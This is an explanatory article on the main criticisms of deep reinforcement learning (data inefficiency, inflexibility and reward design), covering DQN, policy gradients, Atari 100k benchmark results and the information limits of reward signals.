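# Criticisms of deep reinforcement learning: data inefficiency, inflexibility and reward design

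## Deep reinforcement learning and the three criticisms

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The network acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The method became prominent in the 2010s, when the company DeepMind used it to learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and then to beat the best human players of the board game Go. It has since spread to more areas, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers drones, communication networks and language models that reason. The method has drawn criticism from early on, mostly from people who work on it.

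### The problem an agent faces

An agent is whatever makes the choices, and its environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new observation.

Researchers formalise this loop as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that state $s'$ and reward $r$ follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that matters for what happens next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone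 to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. Searching brings in more cans but drains the battery, so the best action depends partly on its later effects.

The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

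The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview by Kevin Murphy, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The agent therefore has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count.

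A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it observes state $s$. A value function estimates expected return. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, the value function or both, because problems such as playing a game from its screen have far too many possible states to list in a table.

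### Two ways to learn

One approach is to learn the values and act on them. If an agent knew the true $Q$ for the best possible policy, it would only have to pick the action with the highest number. Q-learning approaches that function by correcting its own guesses. After each step it compares its earlier estimate with a slightly better informed one, made from the reward that actually arrived plus the estimated value of the next state. With a neural network the update is

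$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\Big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The network's weights are $\theta$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The agent was in state $s$, took action $a$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the network's estimate of the return from taking that action in that state. The term with $\max_{a'}$ is the estimate for the best action $a'$ available in the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts it by one step. $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm holds fixed for a while so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ raises the estimate. Suppose the network predicted a return of 2 for a jump, the jump earned 1 point, and the best action on the next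 screen has an estimated value of 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is 3.97, the error is 1.97, and the update raises the prediction.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the deep Q-network, or DQN, on this rule. A single frame does not satisfy the Markov condition, because it cannot show which way a ball is moving, so they gave the network the last four frames. The agent chose all its actions at random at first, and later one in ten, so that it would keep trying alternatives. They also stored past steps and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too similar for the network to learn much from them. The network beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the 2015 version exceeded human-level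 play on 29 of 49 games, with the same architecture and settings for every game.

The alternative is to adjust the policy directly. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the policy its own adjustable function, separate from any value function, and moved its parameters along the gradient of expected reward. In its simplest form that gradient is

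$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t G_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the average return of the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over $T$-step episodes played with the current policy. $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, and $\gamma^t$ discounts it back to the start of the episode. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step $t$. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in weights that would make that action more likely.

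The algorithm plays an episode, then makes each action more or less likely according to what followed it. It needs no knowledge of the environment to do this. The probability of an episode is a product of terms from the policy and terms from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. The resulting estimate is right on average but very noisy, since the return of one episode also depends on luck and on everything else the agent did. Most current methods reduce the noise by also learning a value function and crediting an action only with the return above what that function predicted.

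Both approaches are model-free, meaning that they learn a policy or values directly from experience without estimating how the environment behaves. A model-based method also learns a predictor of the environment, called a world model, and uses it to choose actions or to practise on imagined experience. Murphy's overview gives the usual reason for learning a world model, which is that model-free methods may have to interact with the environment many times before they find a good policy.

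### The three criticisms

The reinforcement learning formalism is attractive because it is so general. Sutton and Barto propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals, for states, actions and rewards, though they allow that this may not represent every problem usefully. Some researchers have gone further and argued that reward is enough for intelligence. To be a basis for general decision-making, deep reinforcement learning has to achieve in practice what the formalism allows in theory, and critics argue that it falls short. *Open Problems and Modern Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2023) lists three criticisms: the method is data inefficient, it is inflexible, and its rewards are intractable to design.

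The data inefficiency criticism is that an agent needs more interaction to learn a single task than is practical outside a simulator, even when the goal is fixed and the reward is correct. This interaction is measured in experience, such as hours of play or attempts by a robot, not in computing time. Chen confuses the two by blaming the inefficiency on the slowness of backpropagation, the layer-by-layer procedure that adjusts a network's weights. A faster chip would speed up backpropagation, but a robot would still need just as many attempts.

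The inflexibility criticism concerns changes to the task or goal after training. Critics say that a trained policy is tied to its training conditions, so the agent must be retrained for a new goal or even a new colour scheme, and that retraining may overwrite what the network had learned.

The objection to reward design is more fundamental, because it concerns whether anyone can specify the task at all. Chen's example is a robot arm that shares a workspace with a person. The arm should reach its target without hitting anybody, so the designer writes a weighted sum of a task term and a risk term. Somebody then has to decide how many seconds of delay are acceptable to avoid a near miss, and keep retuning that number by hand.

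An agent could avoid any one of these criticisms and still be open to another. Chess has a perfect reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an agent still needs an enormous number of games to learn it. An agent that needed only an hour of practice would reach the wrong result sooner if its reward were wrong. But the problems are also connected, and much of the difficulty of reward design comes from data inefficiency. A reward given only on success, known as a sparse reward, is the easiest kind to get right but the slowest to learn from. Adding rewards for partial progress, known as shaping, speeds up learning but gives the agent something to exploit.

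### Irpan's essay

The texts that made these criticisms well known date from 2016 to 2020, and later sections report what has happened since. The classic statement is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), by Alex Irpan, who was working on robotics at Google Brain. Irpan starts by describing a habit of telling people that reinforcement learning can't solve their problem, and estimates that this is correct at least 70% of the time. Irpan believed that the method could work, and wanted researchers to stop rediscovering the same failures in private.

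Irpan argues that deep reinforcement learning needs too much experience, taking tens of hours to learn Atari games that people pick up in minutes. Even when experience is free, as it is in a simulator, other methods often do better. A standard search algorithm with access to the Atari emulator outscores DQN, a comparison Irpan admits is unfair but defends because sometimes one just wants the thing to work. Deep reinforcement learning also needs a reward that captures exactly what the designer wants. Even with a good reward, the agent can settle into a poor habit, like the simulated two-legged runner that learned to move forward while lying on its back. An agent that does solve the task may only have fitted itself to the training conditions. In one of Irpan's own experiments, an agent trained against a perfect opponent in a simple mathematical game played worse against an imperfect one. Training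 can also fail outright, since otherwise identical runs can succeed or fail depending only on the random seed. Irpan looked for uses in real products and found two, both at Google.

Irpan then turned to the successes and asked what they had in common. None of the conditions on the resulting list is strictly necessary, but the more of them a problem meets, the better its chances:

- Experience is easy to generate in nearly unlimited amounts, as in Atari, Go or a physics simulator.
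- Someone has simplified the problem. OpenAI's first bot for the team strategy game Dota 2 played only the early game, one against one, with a single character.
- The agent can learn by playing against itself, in a competitive game where it controls both sides.
- The reward is clean, learnable and impossible to game, such as a win or a loss.
- If the reward needs shaping, it at least comes quickly and often, as when a fighting-game bot earns reward for every hit that lands.

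The list shows that the three criticisms did not apply to the problems behind the famous victories. Unlimited experience makes data inefficiency harmless, a fixed and simplified game does not test flexibility, and a win or a loss needs no reward design. The victories therefore could not answer the criticisms. Andrey Kurenkov made a similar point that year in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw*, which describes Go as fully observable, easy to simulate and easy to score, and hard only because it has a huge number of possible moves. Kurenkov blamed starting from nothing, and compared it to learning a board game from a friend who tells you the legal moves but neither the aim nor the scoring.

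Irpan's guesses about remedies have held up well. Better hardware might make data inefficiency less of a problem. Learned world models might reduce the experience an agent needs, though Irpan wrote, "Everyone wants to do it, not many people know how." People's demonstrations or ratings might replace the handwritten reward. Experience from earlier tasks might help the agent learn new ones faster, and more varied training environments might keep it from overfitting to one. Reinforcement learning might also be used only as a final step, after another method had done most of the training, which is how developers now use it on language models.

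### The case from cognitive science, and a reply

Lake, Ullman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from psychology in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017), which used the Atari game Frostbite as a test. The player hops across moving ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo, then has to get inside before time runs out. DQN trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than 10% of a professional gamer's score after about two hours of practice. Later variants reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but one of them was still near random play after its first two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

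Lake and colleagues criticized DQN for being inflexible as well as slow to learn. They listed new goals that a person who understands the game could adopt at once and plan for: get the lowest possible score, beat a friend but only just, touch every ice floe exactly once, or die as quickly as possible. DQN would need retraining for each, because it has only its estimates of one particular score. They argue that both problems arise because the network learns a mapping from screens to actions, whereas people build a model of how the game works.

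One of the paper's reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair because human players have years of experience with objects, goals and other games, while the network starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said that this was their point. But the exchange doesn't settle where the human advantage comes from. If it comes mainly from prior knowledge, an agent that acquired such knowledge beforehand might learn quickly with much the same algorithm. If it comes from how people build and use models, the algorithm itself has to change.

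By 2020 some researchers thought the criticisms of deep reinforcement learning were out of date. Tessler's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* answered Irpan directly, arguing that algorithmic advances had tackled most of the problems in Irpan's essay. The evidence included methods that learn from less data or from a fixed store of old data, rewards learned from human preferences, and a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube. By Tessler's standard, deep reinforcement learning "works" if it finds good solutions consistently, without some runs failing for no visible reason. Tessler credited this consistency partly to training at "extreme rates of parallelism". This answers the criticism that training is unstable, but it does much less about data inefficiency, because running many copies of an environment at once improves reliability by using more experience.

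Tessler's list of remaining problems supports the same conclusion. The best discount factor for one simulated robot was wrong for another, so engineers had to tune the settings for each task. An algorithm called TD3 had been reported to fail completely on a simulated humanoid, but a little tuning made it competitive there with the best methods of the time. Tessler concluded that nobody could tell how much of the field's measured progress came from better algorithms rather than more careful tuning.

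## How much experience agents need compared with people

Data inefficiency is the easiest of the three criticisms to measure, because researchers can count every step an agent takes. They have mostly done this on Atari games, where a person's score provides a reference. Early agents were as inefficient as the critics said. The best agents now match a human tester on just over half of a standard set of games after the same amount of practice, though the meaning of that comparison is debatable.

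### Scores and playing time

A raw game score means little on its own. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard human reference scores, which include 30.5 points for Breakout and 42,054.7 for Seaquest. To compare results across games, researchers rescale each score:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

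On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference player, a professional games tester, scores 1, or 100%. The tester practised each game for about two hours, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023). That paper's agent, BBF, scores 2,385 points in Frostbite after two hours. Random play earns 65 points and the tester earned 4,335, so BBF's normalised score is 2,320 / 4,270, or 54%. DQN stayed below 10% on the same game after more than 900 hours.

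The scale has no upper limit, so a few very high scores can dominate the mean. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports game-by-game results for an agent of the same name. Its normalised score works out at 13.8 in Breakout and 0.001 in the detective game Private Eye. Three of the 26 games (Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix) account for more than half of its mean score. Many papers therefore use the median score across games instead, or the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs, but both hide the games on which an agent fails completely.

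Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so training frames can be converted into hours of play. Irpan cited Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined six improvements to DQN and needed about 18 million frames to reach the human level on the median game. That is 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours of play per game. DQN trained for 200 million frames, which is 926 hours or more than 38 days of continuous play, and its median score never reached the human level.

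The benchmark that has since replaced those figures, Atari 100k, allows an agent 400,000 frames on each of 26 games, or 111 minutes of play per game. It is named for the 100,000 decisions, or steps, the agent makes, because the agent chooses a new action only every fourth frame. Anyone comparing papers has to check whether they count frames or steps, since the two differ by a factor of four.

### From DQN to the current record

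The table shows how scores on Atari 100k have risen. The DQN row comes from Korkmaz's *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026), and the other rows come from Wang and colleagues.

| Agent | Year introduced | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| CURL | 2020 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| DrQ | 2020 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
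| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, was the first of these agents to pass the human level on the median game. BBF passed the human level on the interquartile mean without such a model, mainly by using a larger network and training on each piece of experience many more times.

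The highest scores have changed little since 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the record holder. In January 2026, Peng, Li and colleagues claimed new records in *From Observations to Events* for a method that improves existing world-model agents by 10% to 45%. But a 45% gain would leave DreamerV3's mean well below EfficientZero V2's 2.43, so EfficientZero V2 probably still has the highest scores.

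Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five copies of BBF by averaging their value estimates. The interquartile mean rose from 0.84 for one copy to 0.96 for five, with about eight times the computation. Both results used a quarter as many training updates per step as BBF uses at its best. A single network of similar total size scored 0.72, lower than one copy. Researchers usually train a separate agent for each game in the benchmark, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, trained a single agent on all 26 games and reached a mean of 1.10.

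*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) reports a median score of 0.77 on the same 26 games with the same amount of data, but this result is not comparable with scores measured against human players. A score of 1 in that paper matches an expert agent's performance rather than a person's, and the expert also collected the data. A beginner exploring a game on its own would see much less of it in two hours.

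Even the best-scoring agents fail to beat the human reference on some games. EfficientZero V2 beats it on 15 of the 26 games, according to Wang and colleagues' figures. There are nine games, including Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Frostbite, on which neither EfficientZero V2 nor BBF beats it. Results also vary a lot between runs. Feigenbaum and colleagues' five runs of BBF on Frostbite averaged 2,419 points, with a standard deviation of 1,468.

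The choice of games also makes the agents look better. Korkmaz points out that Atari 100k's creators picked games on which either their own method or Rainbow already did well. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on the 29 Atari games outside the benchmark and found them significantly harder, though they were harder for DQN too.

### The rate of improvement

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) tracks how quickly agents came to need less experience. Dorner fixed a level of performance, such as DQN's final median score over 57 Atari games, and read from published training curves how many frames each later algorithm needed to reach it. The lowest number of frames needed halved about every 11 months. When the target was a stronger algorithm's score, the halving time was between 10 and 18 months.

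The trend seems to have continued. BBF appeared eight and a quarter years after the 2015 version of DQN. At Dorner's rate of one halving every 11 months, the experience needed should have fallen 512-fold in that time. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF roughly matches DQN with 500 times less data, but the two studies average over games differently, so the close match is partly luck. Schwarzer and colleagues also describe DQN's training as 256 hours of play, which cannot be right for 200 million frames.

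Dorner also found that the most ambitious projects used more experience every year. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest amount used per game rose from 200 million frames to 90 billion, or 47.6 years of play. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million. Dorner concluded that roughly half of the progress in scores came from using more experience. The headline results of those years are therefore a poor measure of data efficiency, because an agent could set a record while needing far more practice than the one it replaced.

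Agents have also become more data-efficient at controlling simulated robots. In 2018 Irpan wrote that the standard tasks took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn, even though the agent is given the position and speed of every joint and does not have to work them out from images. Dorner estimated that data efficiency on such tasks doubled every 5 to 24 months, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues later gave EfficientZero V2 only 50,000 to 200,000 steps on 20 tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated body walk. It averaged about 725 out of a possible 1,000, whether it received joint readings or camera images, but scored only around 200 at hopping on one leg. Zhang and colleagues' agent succeeded 74.5% of the time on a set of robot-arm tasks within 300,000 steps.

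More complicated control still takes far more experience. Wang and colleagues cite a robot hand controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes using camera images. At ten movements a second, a real hand would need almost four months of nonstop work to do the same.

### Whether the rankings mean what they seem to

Using all these figures to compare methods assumes that a higher score on Atari 100k shows a better way of learning from little data. Korkmaz argues that many researchers drew wrong conclusions from the benchmark because they compared new methods with the wrong older ones. They used the best algorithm at 200 million frames as the one to beat, assuming that it would also be the best at 400,000. Korkmaz shows that this assumption is not necessarily true.

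The theoretical part concerns a simplified setting, in which an agent estimates values as a weighted sum of $d$ features. Its regret is the total reward it loses, compared with the best possible policy, while it learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Korkmaz starts from an earlier result that the best achievable regret in the worst case grows roughly as

$$H\left(d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\;\mathcal{I}\,K\right)$$

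The first term comes from learning the weights. It is larger for a model with more features, but grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. The second term comes from $\mathcal{I}$, the error that remains because the features cannot represent the values exactly. More training never removes this error, so this term grows in proportion to $K$.

Suppose a small model has 10 features and an error of 0.1, while a large one has 100 features and an error of 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the expression in brackets is about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After a million episodes, it is about 326,000 and 110,000, respectively. The small model is better at first because it has less to learn, and the large one is better later because it is more accurate. Korkmaz proves that such reversals exist. The proof does not cover deep networks, whose features change during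 training, so experiments are needed to show whether their ranking also reverses on Atari.

Korkmaz therefore trained seven relatives of DQN on Atari with both small and large amounts of data. One was the dueling network from 2016, which estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds to it. Three were later algorithms (C51, QR-DQN and IQN) that predict the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. Algorithms of this kind held the records at 200 million frames. On Atari 100k, the dueling network had a median score of 0.23, and none of the other six exceeded 0.10. However, its mean score of 0.29 was slightly below those of C51 and another algorithm, Double Q-learning.

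The paper that introduced DrQ, which trains on slightly altered copies of the game images, reported an 82% improvement over a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of data. DrQ is built on the dueling network, but its developers had not compared the two. Korkmaz did and found that DrQ's advantage was 11%. A later re-implementation of DrQ did worse than the dueling network alone. The dueling network's median is also higher than those in the table for SimPLe and CURL, two methods designed to learn from little data.

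Korkmaz ran the older algorithms with DrQ's settings, so the comparison is not purely between old and new ideas. A 2016 network with 2020 settings may be much better than what anyone was running in 2016. Dorner had similarly noticed that two of the biggest advances of 2019 in learning from little data were essentially Rainbow with different settings. So some of the progress attributed to new algorithms came from better tuning, as Tessler had suspected.

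*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examined the Atari 100k benchmark and found that conclusions drawn from average scores often differed substantially from those of a proper statistical analysis. Most papers had ignored the uncertainty that comes from training an agent only a few times.

These objections cast serious doubt on the gains claimed in 2019 and 2020, when the median scores in the table were between 0.14 and 0.42. They cast much less doubt on later gains, because BBF's median is four times the dueling network's and EfficientZero V2's is more than five times. Korkmaz did not test either agent, but a poorly chosen baseline could hardly explain differences that large.

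A good score after two hours of play does not guarantee a good score with more practice. Schwarzer and colleagues trained three agents for ten times as long as the benchmark allows. SPR and an improved version of it stopped getting better, while BBF kept improving and matched the score that Rainbow reaches with 20 times as many steps.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The two-hour limit gives the agent as much practice as the tester had, but the comparison covers only their final performance. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recorded how people improved as they learned several of the games. People played well within minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. An agent that matches the tester after two hours may still have learned more slowly, if the tester did most of the learning in the first ten minutes.

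Lake and colleagues' reviewer made the larger complaint, which concerns people's prior experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much such knowledge helps by preventing players from using some of it. They built a simple platform game, then kept its rules but changed its graphics to hide the visual information that players could use to guess what things were. In some versions, the time people needed to finish the game rose from about two minutes to more than 20. General expectations were critical, such as that the screen contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike.

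The tenfold slowdown in the masked game is much smaller than the gap on Frostbite, where DQN had over 450 times as much practice as the professional it failed to match. The two numbers come from different games, so one cannot simply be divided by the other. People playing the masked game also still knew a lot, for instance that a game has a goal and that dying is bad, which suggests that prior knowledge speeds people up by more than a factor of ten. On the other hand, the strange graphics may have slowed people down just by being confusing, which would make the tenfold figure too high.

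Comparing newer agents with older ones provides better evidence about the learning method. BBF starts each game knowing as little as DQN did, so prior knowledge cannot explain why it needs about 500 times less experience to reach DQN's level. BBF's settings helped even more on the 29 games outside the benchmark, which counts against the objection that its designers built their own knowledge of Atari into them. Much of the original gap between DQN and people was therefore due to DQN's inefficient use of its experience. BBF does require more computation, since it makes eight training updates per step where DQN makes one every four steps.

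Lake and colleagues' critics were right that people's head start matters, but DQN was also a much worse learner than it had to be. It is still unclear from these findings how much of the remaining gap comes from people's head start and how much from agents' weaker learning. That gap includes the nine games where the best agents still trail the human tester, and the speed at which people learn in their first few minutes.

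One way to investigate would be to give an agent prior knowledge and see whether it catches up. Large models trained on text and images have plenty of it and can presumably recognise a ladder or an enemy. *AtariBench* (2026) had such models play 30-second stretches of Atari games and compared them on 16 games with agents that had trained on each game by reinforcement learning. The trained agents came first on 14. General knowledge was evidently not enough to play well without practice. But the comparison with people is about how quickly an agent improves with practice, which the test did not measure.

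## Why learning from reward alone is slow and unstable

People's head start may explain part of the gap between agents and people, and the rest comes from how agents learn. An agent that learns only from reward gets little information from each attempt, cannot tell which of its actions mattered, and may never come across a reward. Small chance events early in training can then decide whether it succeeds.

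### How much information a reward carries

Suppose an agent receives a single reward at the end of each episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Information theory puts a ceiling on what it can learn from that number. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the outcome carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An agent that succeeds half the time gets 1 bit per episode. At a success rate of 1% it gets about 0.08 bits, because almost every episode ends in a failure that it could have predicted. At 0.1% it gets about 0.011 bits, and needs 88 episodes to collect a single bit. The reward is therefore least informative when the agent has most to learn.

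A learner that sees the right answer learns much more than one that sees only a reward. If the learner had given the right answer a probability of $p$, seeing that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, which is large when $p$ is small.

| Success rate | Bits from learning whether it succeeded | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
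| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

An agent may spend much of its training in the lower rows. If every tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of training, an agent that starts at 0.001% needs three of them to reach even 1%.

At a 2016 conference, Yann LeCun, who was in charge of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake is unsupervised learning, the icing is supervised learning, and the cherry is reinforcement learning, as Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts. In a later version of the slide, LeCun (2017) estimated how much a machine has to predict in each kind of learning. He put it at a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, and 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, where people label each example. When a machine predicts missing parts of its input, such as the next frames of a video,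 it has to predict millions of bits, though LeCun warned that these are "unreliable bits".

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised the same problem in an online comment that Irpan quotes, writing that better network designs from supervised learning did little for reinforcement learning because the bottleneck was "credit assignment / supervision bitrate". Karpathy still held this view in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Speaking of language models, which may write for a minute before they receive one number, Karpathy compared training on that number to "sucking supervision through a straw".

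Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a program can check. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimated that the second stage gives the model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than the first.

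The calculation compares bits of information per token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Text becomes more predictable as the model learns, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens on a maths problem and then receive a single bit, whether its answer was right, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. On a long programming task, it may write a million tokens before receiving a single bit.

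The total information from a whole training run is small too. *sft v rl* (2025) reports an estimate by John Schulman of Thinking Machines for a run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt yields about 1 bit, the run yields at most 320,000 bits, which would fit in a 40-kilobyte file. Schulman used this figure to explain why, in experiments, reinforcement learning can work as well when it adjusts only a small set of added weights as when it adjusts the whole model.

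Ord points out that all these figures are upper limits. A model may learn much less than the limit allows, a reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, and much of the information in internet text is worthless. The limit is also much higher in most Atari games, where points arrive throughout the game. BBF reached DQN's level with about a 500th of the experience, and therefore far less reward. So DQN's rewards contained much more information than an agent needs to reach that level, at least if the agent also learns from what it sees on the screen.

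### Whether a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has improved language models a great deal, which is hard to explain if bits per token are what matters. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge, who at first agreed with Ord, notes that reinforcement learning often improves a pretrained model markedly within ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining barely improve a model.

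Millidge's best evidence that the amount of information alone doesn't determine how well a model learns is a comparison with imitation, in which a developer collects a model's own successful attempts and trains the model to predict every token in them. According to Millidge, imitation does worse than reinforcement learning, even though the text is the same and the model gets information from every token instead of one bit per attempt.

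Millidge's explanation is that imitation forces the model to fit every detail of an attempt, including turns of phrase that had nothing to do with its success. The adjustments for those details act as noise and obscure the few that would make the model better at the task. A reward carries only one bit of information, but that bit indicates whether the attempt succeeded.

The argument is plausible, though Millidge calls it speculative and gives no measurements. It also understates the noise in the reward signal. The bit shows whether an attempt succeeded, but the algorithm has to spread it over thousands of tokens, most of which didn't affect the outcome. Millidge concedes in a footnote that this may add a lot of noise, and leaves open which method suffers more from noise.

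Even if Millidge is right, the reply applies only to models that can nearly do the task already and need a small, targeted correction. Millidge accepts that a model could not learn language from rewards, and that agents that started from nothing needed so much play because rewards carry so little information. Millidge also thinks this is why larger networks did little for such agents, since extra capacity is of no use when there is so little information to learn from. BBF is a partial counterexample, because its larger network was one of the main reasons it learned so much from two hours of play.

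Ord similarly argues that a few bits can lead to large gains if they all concern one kind of task, so reinforcement learning can produce great skill within a narrow area. He worries that it will not produce the breadth that came from pretraining, when models picked up abilities nobody had aimed for. Millidge likewise expects sharp gains on the rewarded tasks and little change elsewhere.

### Which actions earned the reward

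The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Karpathy told Patel that reinforcement learning handles this crudely. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, the algorithm makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including those in any mistaken steps the model took before it recovered. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had been good ideas.

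The errors do cancel out eventually. A useless step appears in failed attempts about as often as in successful ones, so over enough attempts its probability goes up as much as it goes down. But the number of attempts this takes grows with the length of the episode. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, show why. For an episode of $T$ steps with a single reward $R$ between 0 and 1, the estimate of the policy gradient is

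$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Without the factor $R$, each term of the sum would average zero given what came before it. The terms therefore add up like the steps of a random walk, and the average squared length of their sum equals the sum of their average squared lengths. If each term's average squared length is at most $C$, the variance of $\hat g$ is at most $CT$. Making an episode ten times as long can therefore multiply the variance of the estimate by ten.

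The bound grows much faster if the agent can earn up to 1 point at every step and the algorithm credits each action with the episode's total reward. $R$ can then be as large as $T$, and because the variance depends on $R^2$, the bound grows as $T^3$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so for long episodes the bound in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) grows only in proportion to $T$.

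A better remedy is to credit each action only with the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot have caused an earlier reward. According to *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019), the variance then no longer depends on the length of the episode. But this doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end of the task, because every action is still credited with it.

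Wei and colleagues measured the noise on two simulated control tasks, with one reward at the end of each episode. Their noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one episode, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. When they lengthened the episodes from 5 steps to 200, $\nu$ rose from 13 to 533 for a swinging pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Training averages the estimates from a batch of $B$ episodes. If the estimates are right on average, the typical agreement between the batch's direction and the true gradient is about

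$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

on a scale where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle. With 64 episodes per batch, the runner's agreement is 0.55 for 5-step episodes but only 0.125 for 200-step episodes. To get back to 0.55, the agent would need 1,792 of the longer episodes for every update.

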